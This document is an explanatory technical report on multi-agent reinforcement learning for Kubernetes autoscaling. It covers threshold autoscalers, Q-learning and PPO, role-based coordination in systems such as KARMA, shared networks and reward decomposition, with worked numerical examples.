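# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for resource scaling: how specialised agents are trained to coordinate and where coordination fails

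## Background: scaling decisions and learning agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning for resource scaling uses several learning programs to decide how much computing power each part of an online service gets as its load rises and falls. Each program, or agent, controls one service, one kind of resource or one type of problem. The agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, which usually combines how fast the service responded with how much hardware it used. Resource scaling, also called autoscaling, is an old problem in data centres, and most operators handle it with fixed rules. Replacing one rule with several agents that learn at the same time adds the problem of coordinating them.

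### What a scaling controller changes

Most research and practice in autoscaling builds on Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, as Xu, Liao and colleagues observed in *Auto-scaling Approaches for Microservice Applications* (2025). A Kubernetes cluster consists of nodes, which are physical or virtual machines. Programs run in containers, which package each program with the files it needs. Kubernetes wraps one or more containers in a pod, though engineers often use "container" and "pod" interchangeably. Identical copies of a pod are called replicas. A large application may have dozens of microservices, which are small services that call one another over the network, and each has its own set of replicas.

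Each container can have a reservation and a limit for processor time, and another pair for memory. The reservation, which Kubernetes calls a "request", is the amount the node keeps available for the container. The limit is the most the container may use. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, the scheduler, which picks a node for each new pod, places a pod only where all the reservations together fit within the node's capacity. It doesn't check limits this way, so the limits on one node can add up to more than the node has. This does no harm until several containers get busy at once.

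A container that reaches its processor limit slows down, because the operating system withholds processor time until the next accounting period. If a container exceeds its memory limit, the operating system may kill it to reclaim the memory.

Horizontal scaling changes the number of replicas. Vertical scaling changes the processor or memory limit of each replica, often together with the reservation. Gupta, Islam and Buyya (2025), in *Proactive and Reactive Autoscaling Techniques for Edge Computing*, add cluster scaling, which changes the number of nodes, and call horizontal scaling the most common type. Vertical scaling was long awkward because changing a pod's resources generally meant replacing the pod. Kubernetes made resizing a running container a stable feature in version 1.35. New replicas and higher limits draw on the same hardware until someone adds a node.

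The controller needs some standard for "enough". Operators usually state one as a service-level objective (SLO), a target for a measured quantity. One example, from Google's *Service Level Objectives*, is that 99% of calls finish in under 100 milliseconds. The percentage matters because averages hide slow responses. Google describes a system where a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds and 5% of requests take 20 times as long. If all the others took exactly 50, the average would be about 98 milliseconds, which would meet a 100-millisecond target even though one request in twenty took a full second.

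Too little capacity can break an SLO abruptly. In *CPU-Limits kill Performance*, Shetty, Shwartz and colleagues (2025) describe a container limited to 0.6 of a processor core, which allows it 60 milliseconds of processor time in every 100. Each request needs about 26 milliseconds. Two requests finish within the allowance, but the third gets only 8 milliseconds of work before it has to wait 40 for the next period, so it takes 66 in all. They also experimented on a hotel-booking test application with 19 pods. Putting a limit on one pod made the slowest responses of the whole application five times slower, even though the pod used no less processor time than before.

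Shetty and colleagues conclude that services with tight response times should have processor reservations but no processor limits. This is a serious objection to much autoscaling research, including some learned controllers, because those systems adjust processor limits. Replica counts, reservations and memory limits would still be worth controlling.

Too much capacity costs money. To keep slow responses within target under processor limits, Shetty and colleagues had to reserve 25% to 45% more processor time than a social-network test application used. Real clusters seem to have far more unused capacity than that. Cast AI's *2026 State of Kubernetes Optimization Report* (2026) covers tens of thousands of clusters, measured before their owners switched on the company's automation. It reports that average processor utilisation was 8% in 2025, down from 10% a year earlier. Cast AI sells software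 that cuts this waste, and its customers presumably came because they had some to cut, so the figure may overstate the waste in clusters generally.

### The standard threshold rules

The baseline for any learned controller is the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler that comes with Kubernetes. An operator chooses a metric and a target, for instance average processor use at 60% of the reservation. Every 15 seconds, by default, the autoscaler computes

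$$\text{desired replicas} = \left\lceil \text{current replicas} \times \frac{\text{current value}}{\text{target value}} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Four replicas running at 90% against a target of 60% give 4 × 1.5 = 6 replicas.

The formula alone would make the replica count jitter, so the autoscaler damps its changes, as Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* describes. It leaves the count unchanged while the ratio is within 10% of 1, which for a 60% target means a measured value between 54% and 66%. When scaling down, it uses the highest count it computed in the past five minutes, so a short lull doesn't remove replicas. With several metrics, it computes a count for each and uses the largest.

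Vertical scaling has its own tool, which operators install separately. Kubernetes' *Vertical Pod Autoscaling* describes a recommender that works from past and current usage, and an updater that either replaces pods or resizes them in place. For memory, the recommender takes the 90th percentile of use over eight days and adds a 15% margin, according to *VERA* (Pramono, Ren and Peng, 2026), which presents a learned alternative to the recommender.

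These rules take little computation, and an engineer can immediately see why they triggered a scaling action. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and the usual horizontal rule doesn't include response time. Small differences in the threshold can have a large effect. When Shetty and colleagues raised the load on their social-network application by 25%, it took four times as long to get back within the SLO with a threshold of 70% as with 60%.

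The rules also respond to only part of the system. *Optimal Configuration of API Resources in Cloud Native Computing* (2025) contains a trace in which processor use triggers scaling and memory stays over-provisioned, because each new replica adds a full allotment of both. Autoscalers also typically act on one service at a time, although the services depend on each other. If the front end gets more replicas, the database behind it gets more calls.

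### One learning agent

Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-set rule with one that improves through experience. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Job Scheduling and Resource Management in Cloud Computing* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. The system then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action.

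The agent's policy π is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it observes into an action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

For example, Pramono and colleagues' agent VERA sets the memory limit for scientific and data-analysis jobs in a cluster. Its state is a list of 14 measurements, including the memory in use, the current limit and the processor load. Its action is a number $a$ between −1 and 1, and VERA multiplies the limit by $1 + 0.10a$. An action of −0.5 lowers a 20-gigabyte limit to 19 gigabytes. The agent acts every two seconds in training, and the limit must stay between 64 megabytes and twice the operator's original setting.

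The reward has six parts, two of which largely determine its value. If the job needs more memory than the limit allows, the reward is between −2 and −4. Otherwise, the main term depends on the share of the limit in use. It is about 0.58 at 50% and peaks at 1 at 87%. Above 87% it drops much faster, reaching zero at 97%, because a little wasted memory does far less harm than a crash that destroys hours of computation.

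Running out of memory while a job is active also ends the training episode. Pramono and colleagues explain that otherwise a policy could increase its total reward by sharply cutting the memory limit, taking the penalty once and then collecting efficiency rewards for the rest of the job. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead still counts for 37% of an immediate one, so a long run of small gains can easily outweigh a single loss.

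An agent rarely observes the full state of its environment. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) separates the environment's hidden state from the observation the agent receives. This distinction matters in scaling because a single reading of memory use does not show whether use is rising or falling. Pramono and colleagues therefore added the recent trend and the highest use so far to the agent's inputs.

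#### Value functions and Q-learning

A reward measures only the last step, but a good decision also depends on what happens afterwards, which value functions take into account. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$.

Q-learning estimates the action values of the best policy directly. After each step it moves the old estimate a little way towards a new one:

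$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and α is the learning rate. Suppose the estimate for "add a replica" is 4, the step brings a reward of 2, the best estimate in the next state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The update target is 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 4 to 6.5, which gives 4.25. Once the estimates are good, the agent takes the action with the highest value.

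That works well for a short list of actions (remove a replica, hold, add one), but it is awkward when the action can be any number between −1 and 1, as in VERA, because there is no list to take the maximum over.

#### Actor-critic training and PPO

Actor-critic methods train two networks. The actor is the policy, and gives a probability for each action. The critic estimates the state value. Their meeting point is the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the critic expected. In its simplest form it is

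$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A positive advantage makes the action more probable in future, and a negative one makes it less so.

The danger is a lucky or unlucky batch of experience that shifts the policy too far in one go. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, addresses this with a clip. Let $w_t$ be the probability of the chosen action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

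$$\min\left( w_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t \right)$$

with ε commonly at 0.2. Say the old policy adds a replica with probability 0.30, and doing so turned out well. Raising the probability to 0.36 improves the score, and raising it further brings no extra gain. The clip takes away the incentive for a big change without strictly forbidding one. If a change makes matters worse, the minimum keeps the whole penalty.

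Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks with three runs each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average was 0.82 with the clip at 0.2, and −0.39, worse than acting at random, with no clip or other restraint. The argument for limiting updates also applies to clusters, though they differ from robots. Crashes are rare in VERA's training data, and Pramono and colleagues chose PPO partly because one bad update could wipe out what the policy had learned. *K8S Power Irrigation* (2026), in which an agent adjusts the power settings of processors, favours PPO over Q-learning for a similar reason, since small, smooth updates suit workloads that keep changing.

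Over 100 runs, the best version of VERA, a single agent, would have reclaimed 31.6% of the gap between the original memory limit and average use. The figure for the vertical autoscaler was −7.9%, because it would have raised limits overall. Memory use exceeded VERA's limit in one run and the vertical autoscaler's in 30. However, Pramono and colleagues logged both sets of limits and applied neither, so every job ran with its original memory. The vertical autoscaler was also not a strong baseline here, because it depends on history, which a job on its first run does not have.

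An agent can adjust the fixed rule instead of replacing it. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), a PPO agent sets the horizontal autoscaler's utilisation target. The autoscaler still sets the replica count, so its built-in safeguards still apply.

### Several agents

The Markov game extends the decision process to $N$ agents. It has a set of states and a discount factor as before, but each agent $i$ has its own set of actions $A_i$ and its own reward function $R_i$. The next state depends on the joint action, the list of what all the agents did:

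$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^N)$$

Every reward also depends on what the other agents do at the same moment, so the payoff from adding a replica shifts during training as those agents learn. Under partial observation, agent $i$ receives only $o_t^i$, perhaps the load and response times of its own service, and its policy $\pi_i$ must choose an action from that observation or from the history of such observations.

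Whether the agents share a goal affects how coordination can fail. When one company runs the whole application, it can give every agent the same team reward, $R_1 = R_2 = \dots = R_N$, computed from the performance of the whole system. Any outcome that is better for one agent is then better for all, so although the agents may still interfere with each other, they do so only because they lack information or have learned poorly.

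Tenants of a public cloud, by contrast, are separate customers who share the same machines. Each gains by taking capacity, which leaves less for its neighbours. No single total measures success for all of them, so analysts look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Whether agents compete depends on how they are rewarded and has little to do with who owns the services. If one company owns two services but each service's agent is rewarded only for that service's response times, the agents compete for the node as tenants would.

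If the agents share a goal, a single controller could replace them, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of services. With 12 services and three actions for each (remove a replica, hold or add one), the controller must choose among $3^{12}$ = 531,441 joint actions at every step, and a thirteenth service would triple that. A Q-learning table with one entry for each joint action in each state would be impractical, because the controller would never try most of the entries even once.

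There are too many combinations of actions for a table that scores each one, but central control is still possible. One neural network can take in the state of the whole cluster and produce three scores for each service, 36 in all, or only 12 numbers if its outputs are continuous. Such a controller does not score every combination separately, but it could never have learned all those scores anyway. It does need all the measurements in one place before each decision, and somebody has to change its inputs and outputs whenever a service is added or removed. Separate agents avoid both requirements, but they have to coordinate.

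A small invented example illustrates that drawback. Traffic surges at a service on a node with little spare capacity. A replica agent can add a replica or hold, and a CPU agent can raise the CPU limit or hold. Both receive the team reward shown in the table.

| | CPU agent holds | CPU agent raises the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Replica agent holds** | 0 | 8 |
| **Replica agent adds a replica** | 10 | −6 |

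Either action alone relieves the surge, and adding a replica works slightly better. Doing both overcommits the node, so its containers compete for too little processor time and everything on it slows down.

A single controller that knew these four numbers would choose the actions that earn 10. Two agents that choose separately can miss that outcome, although they want the same thing. If each assumes that the other will hold, each has good reason to act, and the team ends up with −6, which is worse than the 0 they would get if both held. They can also settle on 8, and reaching 10 from there requires both to change at once, because either change alone lowers the reward. It would fall to −6 if only the replica agent changed, by adding a replica, and to 0 if only the CPU agent changed, by holding.

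## Roles: dividing the scaling task among specialised agents

In the two-agent example, either agent could deal with the surge, and the team loses points when both do. An operator can prevent this by giving each agent a role in advance. Suppose the CPU agent may raise the limit only when the service already has its maximum number of replicas. The replica agent can then add a replica without risking that the CPU agent acts at the same time, and the team earns 10 points.

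### The three parts of a role

A role gives an agent a lasting share of the work. In the notation of the Markov game, it can restrict the agent's action set $A_i$, select the measurements in its observation $o_t^i$, or set the objective expressed by its reward function $R_i$. Many roles do all three, but one is enough. For example, the rule for the CPU agent changes only its permitted actions.

A role's limit on actions works from the first step of training, however little the agent has learned, whereas its objective has no effect until the agent has learned to pursue it. The objective may also conflict with the team reward. A narrow observation makes learning easier because there are fewer inputs, but it can hide something the agent needs. For example, a CPU agent that can't observe the replica count can't tell when it is its turn to act.

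Agents have different roles when they scale different things or are trained on different rewards. Having several agents or several neural networks is not enough. An agent is whatever chooses its own action at each step, while a network is a set of learned parameters that more than one agent can use. For example, two agents running copies of the same network have different roles if each scales a different service, but agents with separately trained networks have no distinct roles if they can all scale anything and are trained on the same reward.

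"Multi-agent" sometimes describes how a system was trained, without implying any division of labour. *A deep reinforcement learning based algorithm for time and cost optimized scaling* (Mampage, Karunasekera and Buyya, 2025) describes a multi-agent scaler for serverless functions, small programs that a cloud provider starts on demand. Its three or five learners each work on their own copy of a simulated cluster, send updates to one global policy, and regularly refresh their own networks from it. No learner is affected by another's scaling actions, and training produces a single policy.

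That policy handles horizontal and vertical scaling together. It acts on one function at a time, choosing the processor utilisation that triggers new replicas and the changes to each replica's processor and memory allocations. Each of these three choices has 11 levels. The network gives a separate set of probabilities for each choice, so it needs 33 outputs rather than the 1,331 needed to list every combination.

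Mampage and colleagues compared the policy with several fixed rules and a Q-learning agent, in simulations driven by request patterns from Microsoft's cloud. At 20 to 40 requests per second, the version trained purely for performance cut relative response times by up to 23% compared with a processor-use threshold of 50%. At 5 to 20 requests per second, the threshold did about as well or better. A different version, trained only on cost, cut machine costs by up to 45% but had the worst response times of all.

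The Q-learning agent did worse than the main policy, which Mampage and colleagues attribute partly to its having only one learner. But the agent also used a different algorithm and had only four levels for each choice, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of learners. Even if it could, it would be evidence for the value of gathering experience in parallel, which is unrelated to dividing the task into roles.

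### Ways to divide the work

The most obvious division is by service. Each agent sets the number of replicas or the resource limits for one service and mainly needs that service's measurements. In the earlier case of 12 services, 12 small decisions replace one choice among 531,441. The agents still affect each other because the services call one another. When one agent scales its service, the load on another agent's service can rise, and that second agent may not be able to predict the increase. The agents also share hardware, so two of them can try to use the last free processor core on a node.

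Dividing the task by mechanism means that one agent sets the number of replicas for every service and another sets all the processor limits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-based Methods for Serverless Stream Processing Engines* (Read, Dehury and colleagues, 2024) proposes something close to this for systems that analyse data continuously as it arrives. One agent would set the size of the cluster, a second the number of replicas of each component, a third the placement of those replicas on machines, and a fourth their processor and memory allocations. A fifth would tune the engine's own settings, such as queue sizes. The paper presents this design as a vision for future research and offers little evidence on how well such agents would cooperate.

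Dividing the task by mechanism lets one agent account for the calls between services. As Read and colleagues point out, changing the replicas of one component almost always means changing those before and after it. But each agent then has many more joint actions to choose from. If 12 services each need a replica decision and a processor decision, with three options apiece, dividing by service gives 12 agents with nine joint actions each, while dividing by mechanism gives two agents with 531,441 each. A network with separate outputs for each service avoids listing them all.

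It also gives the agents two ways to add the same capacity, which causes the problem in the two-agent example. If four replicas are running at 90% of their processor reservations and the target is 60%, either adding two replicas or raising every reservation by half would reach the target. If the two agents do both, the service has the capacity of nine original replicas when it needs only six, and utilisation drops to 40%.

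Agents can also correspond to nodes. *AGMARL-DKS* (Hamzeh, 2026) uses one agent per node to decide where new pods should run, but the agents don't change the number of replicas. When a pod arrives, each agent gives its own node three scores between 0 and 1, for fault tolerance, utilisation and cost. A fixed central rule then compares the nodes' scores in order of priority, starting with fault tolerance. Each agent observes ten measurements of its own node and 16 numbers computed from the whole cluster by a graph neural network, which passes information between connected nodes. All the agents receive the same reward.

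The agents in Hamzeh's system do the same kind of work, but each may score only its own node. They are coupled because a pod can go to only one node. An agent that habitually gives high scores will draw pods away from better nodes, so the scores have to be comparable. The central rule picks a single winner, which prevents two agents from acting on the same pod but also means that the agents aren't fully independent when they run. This division would work poorly for setting replica counts, because the replicas of one service usually sit on several nodes and no single agent would control the total.

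The last option is to give each agent one type of problem, wherever in the application it occurs. A single agent can then handle a problem that spans several services. However, several agents may control the same replica count, which couples them more closely than any of the other divisions does. KARMA is built this way, and its designers tested the roles separately from the number of agents.

### KARMA: one agent for each type of failure

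*Streamlining Resilient Kubernetes Autoscaling with Multi-Agent Systems* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) presents KARMA, a system for applications that must keep working through crashes, overloads and attacks. The test application has four services that call one another in a chain. Learning by trial and error on a live cluster would cause the outages that KARMA is meant to prevent, so KARMA first builds a simulated cluster.

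KARMA records how the real cluster changes at each step. For each service it stores nine numbers, including the running and failed pods, the waiting requests, the processor and memory use, and the traffic in and out. When the agents act in the simulation, KARMA searches its records for the same state and actions. If it finds them, it returns the state that followed. Otherwise, a neural network with three hidden layers of 128 units predicts the next state. Soulé and colleagues measure accuracy as performance on the real cluster relative to performance in the simulation, and report 94.9% with the network and 83.5% with the records alone.

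The simulation also contains an attacker. It picks a service that accepts outside traffic, raises or lowers the traffic there, and can corrupt the data so that pods crash more often. The defending agents each choose one service per step and change its replica count by up to three in either direction. Their team reward is a weighted sum of five measures:

$$R = 0.2\,\big[\,s + (1-f) + (1-\ell) + e + c\,\big]$$

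Here $s$ is the share of requests that succeed, $f$ the share of pods that have failed, $\ell$ the latency as a fraction of the acceptable maximum, $e$ the share of entry points still available, and $c$ the outgoing traffic as a fraction of the expected level. Both $\ell$ and $c$ are capped at 1. If 90% of requests succeed, 10% of pods have failed, latency is half the acceptable maximum, every entry point is available and outgoing traffic is 80% of the expected level, the reward is 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.8) = 0.82. The attacker's reward is the negative of this.

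Soulé and colleagues then give each agent a role and a mission. A role, which they define more narrowly than this report does, is a function that takes the agent's history and current observation and returns a set of authorised actions. The limit can be hard, so that the agent must choose from the set, or soft, so that it may choose any action but receives a bonus for an authorised one or a penalty for any other. A mission is an extra reward for progress on the agent's own type of problem. In the terms used above, KARMA's "role" supplies the permitted actions and its "mission" the objective.

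| Manager | Condition it responds to | Mission reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | More than 30 requests waiting at a service, or incoming traffic above a set multiple of outgoing traffic | Minus the number of waiting requests |
| Denial-of-service | Request rate and its recent growth both above set thresholds | Minus a weighted sum of downtime and average latency |
| Failure | A pod has failed more often than a set number of times | Minus total downtime |
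| Resource | Total processor use above 90% | Minus the processor and memory use of critical services |

If requests pile up at service A and delay service B, the bottleneck manager should add replicas of A and leave unrelated services alone. The denial-of-service manager deals with attackers who flood the application with requests. When processor use gets too high, the resource manager removes replicas from non-critical services but always leaves at least one. All four agents train together with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, and then change replica counts on the real cluster through Kubernetes.

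The managers have different roles, but the actions Soulé and colleagues define for them can only change a replica count. This is true even of the denial-of-service manager, whose mission they describe as isolating the affected services. The rules also don't prevent the managers from undoing each other's work. Suppose a non-critical service has 40 requests waiting while total processor use is at 93%. The bottleneck manager has reason to add two replicas, and the resource manager has reason to remove two. Both actions are within their roles, and together they leave the count unchanged.

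The resource mission's reward is also odd on its own, because it is highest when the critical services use no processor time or memory, as they would if they were down. The team reward has to compensate for this.

### How much of KARMA's gain comes from roles

Soulé and colleagues compared KARMA with versions that lack some of its parts, the standard Kubernetes autoscaler, and AWARE, an earlier reinforcement-learning scaler. The test scenarios covered bottlenecks, denial-of-service attacks, pod failures, resource shortages and a mixture of all four. The figures below are averages over ten evaluation runs. The first two columns of results cover all the scenarios, and the last two cover only the denial-of-service attack.

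| System | Requests that succeeded | Requests still waiting | Recovery after attack | Services available during attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard autoscaler | 64.8% | 20.7% | 80.7 s | 65.6% |
| AWARE | 80.6% | 13.3% | 49.5 s | 83.6% |
| One agent, no roles | 72.6% | 17.0% | 60.3 s | 72.4% |
| One agent, hard roles | 80.8% | 15.4% | 48.5 s | 77.5% |
| Several agents, no roles | 87.7% | 9.3% | 43.5 s | 82.0% |
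| Several agents, soft roles | 82.0% | 15.0% | 38.8 s | 86.0% |
| Several agents, hard roles (KARMA) | 90.9% | 5.9% | 33.0 s | 90.7% |

KARMA ranks first in every column. Soulé and colleagues attribute this to its structured coordination, which they say avoids redundant and conflicting scaling actions. But none of their measures counts conflicting actions, so this explanation has to be inferred from the comparisons.

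Most of the improvement in request success comes from using several agents, even without roles. Going from one agent to several adds 15.1 percentage points, and hard roles add another 3.2. Even the first gain may owe little to coordination, because each agent can change only one service per step. If the single agent had the same action set, it needed four steps to adjust a chain of four services, while four agents could do it in one. A fairer comparison would use a single network with four outputs, which could change every service at once, but Soulé and colleagues did not include one.

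Hard roles raised the lone agent's success rate by 8.2 points, even though it had no other agents to divide the work with. The most likely reason is that the rules contain expert knowledge, such as how many waiting requests are too many and which services should give way. Hard roles cut failed requests by a similar proportion for the lone agent (30%, from 27.4% of all requests to 19.2%) and the team (26%, from 12.3% to 9.1%). If the main benefit came from preventing agents from interfering with each other, the team should have gained noticeably more.

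The variability of the results better supports the interpretation that roles help agents coordinate. In the mixed scenario, the standard deviation of the reward was 11.1% for a single agent, both with and without roles. For several agents, it fell from 10.7% without roles to 5.3% with hard roles. In this scenario, roles reduced variability only when there were other agents to coordinate with, as would be expected if they created a real division of labour.

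The results for soft roles are harder to explain. Agents with soft roles scored 5.7 points lower on request success than agents without roles, and left more requests waiting. During the denial-of-service attack, however, they recovered faster and had higher availability. Soulé and colleagues suggest that soft limits let agents explore in ways that sometimes delay the best response. But agents without roles can explore even more freely, and they served more requests. A more plausible explanation is that the bonuses and penalties change what the agents are trying to maximise. Under a soft limit, an agent can collect a bonus for an authorised action that does nothing for the requests in the queue, whereas a hard limit offers no such bonus.

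Hard roles also shortened training, from 1,800 episodes to 950 and from four hours to an hour and a half. This is unsurprising, since each agent has fewer actions to try. A single agent with hard limits on its actions might well learn faster too, but Soulé and colleagues give training times only for teams.

The success rate had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points in the mixed scenario. If it was similar elsewhere, chance variation in the evaluation runs would rarely produce a difference between two ten-run averages as large as the 3.2-point gain from hard roles. A newly trained set of agents might still behave differently, which repeated evaluation doesn't measure.

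The cluster had one worker node with eight processor cores, which makes shortages easy to produce but leaves no choice about where to place pods. It also had four services for four managers, so agents without roles could have settled into managing one service each. Soulé and colleagues acknowledge the single node as a limitation, along with the specialist knowledge needed to write the roles. It would help a great deal to see how the hand-written rules perform alone, with no learning. If they reached, say, 85%, reinforcement learning could account for little of the result.

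On this evidence, hard roles are a good way to build an engineer's knowledge into a learned controller. It is less clear that they help agents coordinate, and the main reason to think they do is the drop in reward variation.

### Roles that agents learn

Writing roles by hand takes expertise, and the roles may not suit a particular application. Agents can instead learn to specialise during training. ROMA (2020) and RODE (2021) are well-known early attempts at this. ROMA gives each agent's policy an extra input, a learned code that acts as the agent's role. RODE groups the available actions, so that each role is a shorter list of actions to choose from. Both are general methods that were not designed specifically for computing clusters.

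KARMA also has a procedure for defining roles that is partly learned and partly manual. After training, it groups agents whose sequences of actions look alike, allowing for differences in timing, and an engineer names each group. Soulé and colleagues propose starting with few limits, finding the roles that emerge, and imposing them in the next round of training. Grouping agents by behaviour gave a purity of 62.7% for agents without roles and 89.4% for agents with hard roles, where 100% would mean that no group mixed different kinds of behaviour. The four managers in the main experiments were still written by hand, so the full cycle of discovering and imposing roles remains a proposal.

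Methods for producing specialists take it for granted that specialists are useful. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, ask when that is true. In their model, $N$ agents divide their effort among $M$ tasks. Agent $i$ puts effort $r_{ij}$ into task $j$, and its efforts add up to at most 1. An inner function $T$ turns all the effort on one task into a score for that task, and an outer function $U$ combines the scores into the team reward:

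$$R = U\big(T(r_{11},\dots,r_{N1}),\ \dots,\ T(r_{1M},\dots,r_{NM})\big)$$

The value of diversity is defined as the best reward agents can earn when they may divide their effort differently, minus the best reward they can earn when they must all divide it in the same way.

Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks. A task's score is the largest effort that any one agent puts into it, and the team reward is the lower of the two scores. Identical agents do best by splitting their effort equally, which gives a reward of 0.5. If each agent takes a different task, both scores are 1 and so is the reward, so diversity adds 0.5. If a task's score is instead the agents' average effort, two specialists score 0.5 on each task, the same as two generalists, and diversity adds nothing.

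Amir and colleagues prove a general version. Diversity helps if concentrating the same total effort in fewer agents raises a task's score and the team reward rises with every task's score. The exception is when identical agents would do best by all working on a single task. If spreading the effort evenly never lowers a task's score, diversity brings no gain. In short, specialists are useful when one committed agent is enough for a task and the team needs all the tasks done.

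Their experiments support this. In a one-step game with four agents and four tasks, the gains from the learned policies matched the predictions over nine training runs for each reward. The same pattern held when agents moved towards goals in a simulated space, and when two chasers tried to catch two runners. Amir and colleagues also wrote a search program that adjusts the reward to make diversity as valuable as possible. Starting from plain averages, it arrived at the kind of reward that the theory predicts.

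A chain of services fits the description fairly well, because a request has to pass through all of them and the worst one limits the whole application, much as the lowest score does in the model. Diversity can also help when each agent must put all its effort into one task, even if a task's score is only the average effort, because identical agents all pick the same task and leave the rest undone. KARMA's agents each change one service per step, so four agents that made the same choice would leave three services unchanged at that step.

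An important limitation of the model is its assumption that more effort never lowers a task's score, because in a cluster it can. In the two-agent example, a second helpful action takes the team from 10 to −6. This probably strengthens the case for dividing the work, but it doesn't support dividing it by hand, and KARMA's agents without assigned roles came within 3.2 points of those with them.

### Sharing one network among several agents

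Sharing network parameters also affects whether agents specialise. The main argument for sharing is that every agent's experience trains the same network. With 12 agents, each step gives the shared network 12 training examples, while 12 separate networks would get one each. A new service can also start with a policy already trained on the other services' experience.

Mampage and colleagues' results give some idea of the benefit, since their learners all contribute to one policy. Training levelled off after about 300 episodes both with three learners and nine functions and with five learners and 15 functions. The policy had more to learn in the larger setting, but five learners also gathered more experience in each episode.

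The argument against sharing is that agents with the same network and the same input must behave alike. Suppose the replica agent and the CPU agent both observe only that traffic has surged, and share a network that says "act" with probability $p$. They choose separately, so the expected team reward is

$$10\,p(1-p) + 8\,p(1-p) - 6\,p^2 = 18p - 24p^2$$

This is highest at $p = 0.375$, where it equals 3.375. Two agents that can't tell themselves apart will average no more than that however long they train, although a reward of 10 is available. They can't learn that one of them should act and the other should hold.

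Adding an input that identifies the agent can be enough to fix this. The shared network can then learn to act when the label is "replica agent" and hold when it is "CPU agent", and the team earns 10. Other methods that Amir and colleagues review share only some layers, switch off different parts of a common network for different agents, or use a second network to generate each agent's parameters. They all give up some shared experience so that agents can specialise more.

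Agents with identical networks can sometimes take on different roles if they have richer observations. When Amir and colleagues made such agents better able to sense one another, separate networks no longer had an advantage. An agent that can tell where its teammates are heading can go somewhere else, even if they all run the same policy. Scaling agents may need little extra information to do this, because their measurements already differ between services. Mampage and colleagues' policy receives each function's request rate, resource allocation and typical use per request, so it can treat a memory-intensive function differently from a light one without a separate network for each.

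A shared network that takes those measurements as inputs is a sensible starting point for agents divided by service. Separate networks make more sense when the agents do different jobs, such as when one sets replica counts and another sets memory limits. Those two agents have different actions and may need different inputs, so they have less to share. Separate networks may also be worthwhile when one service is both unusual and important, since a shared network will mostly learn from the ordinary services.

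## Reward decomposition: what each agent is rewarded for

When several agents act on a cluster, they produce one joint outcome, but each agent needs its own signal to learn from. Reward decomposition turns the joint outcome into these separate signals. KARMA gives each agent a team reward plus a mission reward for that agent's own type of problem. Other systems use only one of the two, or try to calculate how much each agent contributed.

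### Four kinds of reward

Let $a$ be the joint action, $a_i$ agent $i$'s part of it and $a_{-i}$ what all the other agents did. The main options are then:

| Reward for agent $i$ | Formula |
|---|---|
| Local | $L_i(s,a)$, computed from agent $i$'s own service |
| Team | $R(s,a)$, the same number for every agent |
| Mixed | $\beta L_i(s,a) + R(s,a)$ |
| Difference | $D_i = R(s,a) - R(s,(c_i, a_{-i}))$ |

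In the mixed reward, the weight β sets how much the agent's own service counts. The difference reward subtracts the team reward that would have resulted if agent $i$ had taken a default action $c_i$, such as holding, and the other agents had acted as they did.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, describe two properties that a good reward should have, alignment and learnability. A reward is aligned, or "factored" in their terms, if any change in an agent's behaviour that raises its own reward does not lower the team's. Learnability is how strongly an agent's own behaviour affects its reward compared with everyone else's behaviour.

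When there are many agents, a team reward is hard to learn from, though it is always aligned. Local rewards are usually easy to learn from but can be badly misaligned. The difference reward is aligned because its second term doesn't depend on $a_i$, so any change of action that raises $D_i$ raises the team reward by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the variation that other agents cause, which should make $D_i$ easier to learn from than the team reward.

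### Hoarding under local rewards

Suppose two services share a full node and both respond in 50 milliseconds. Each agent's local reward is minus its own service's response time. The first agent takes a processor core from the second service, which cuts its own response time to 45 milliseconds and raises the other's to 90. The first agent's reward rises by 5 points, but the total response time rises by 35 milliseconds. The second agent would also gain by taking the core back, and neither agent gains by leaving capacity free.

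Penalising each agent for the cores it holds would discourage this hoarding, but no fixed penalty suits every situation. Taking an extra core on an empty node harms no other agent, while here it adds 40 milliseconds to the neighbour's response time. The difference reward adjusts to the situation because it measures how much the agent's action changes the team reward. If the team reward is minus the total response time, it falls from −100 to −135 when the first agent takes the core, so that agent's difference reward is −35.

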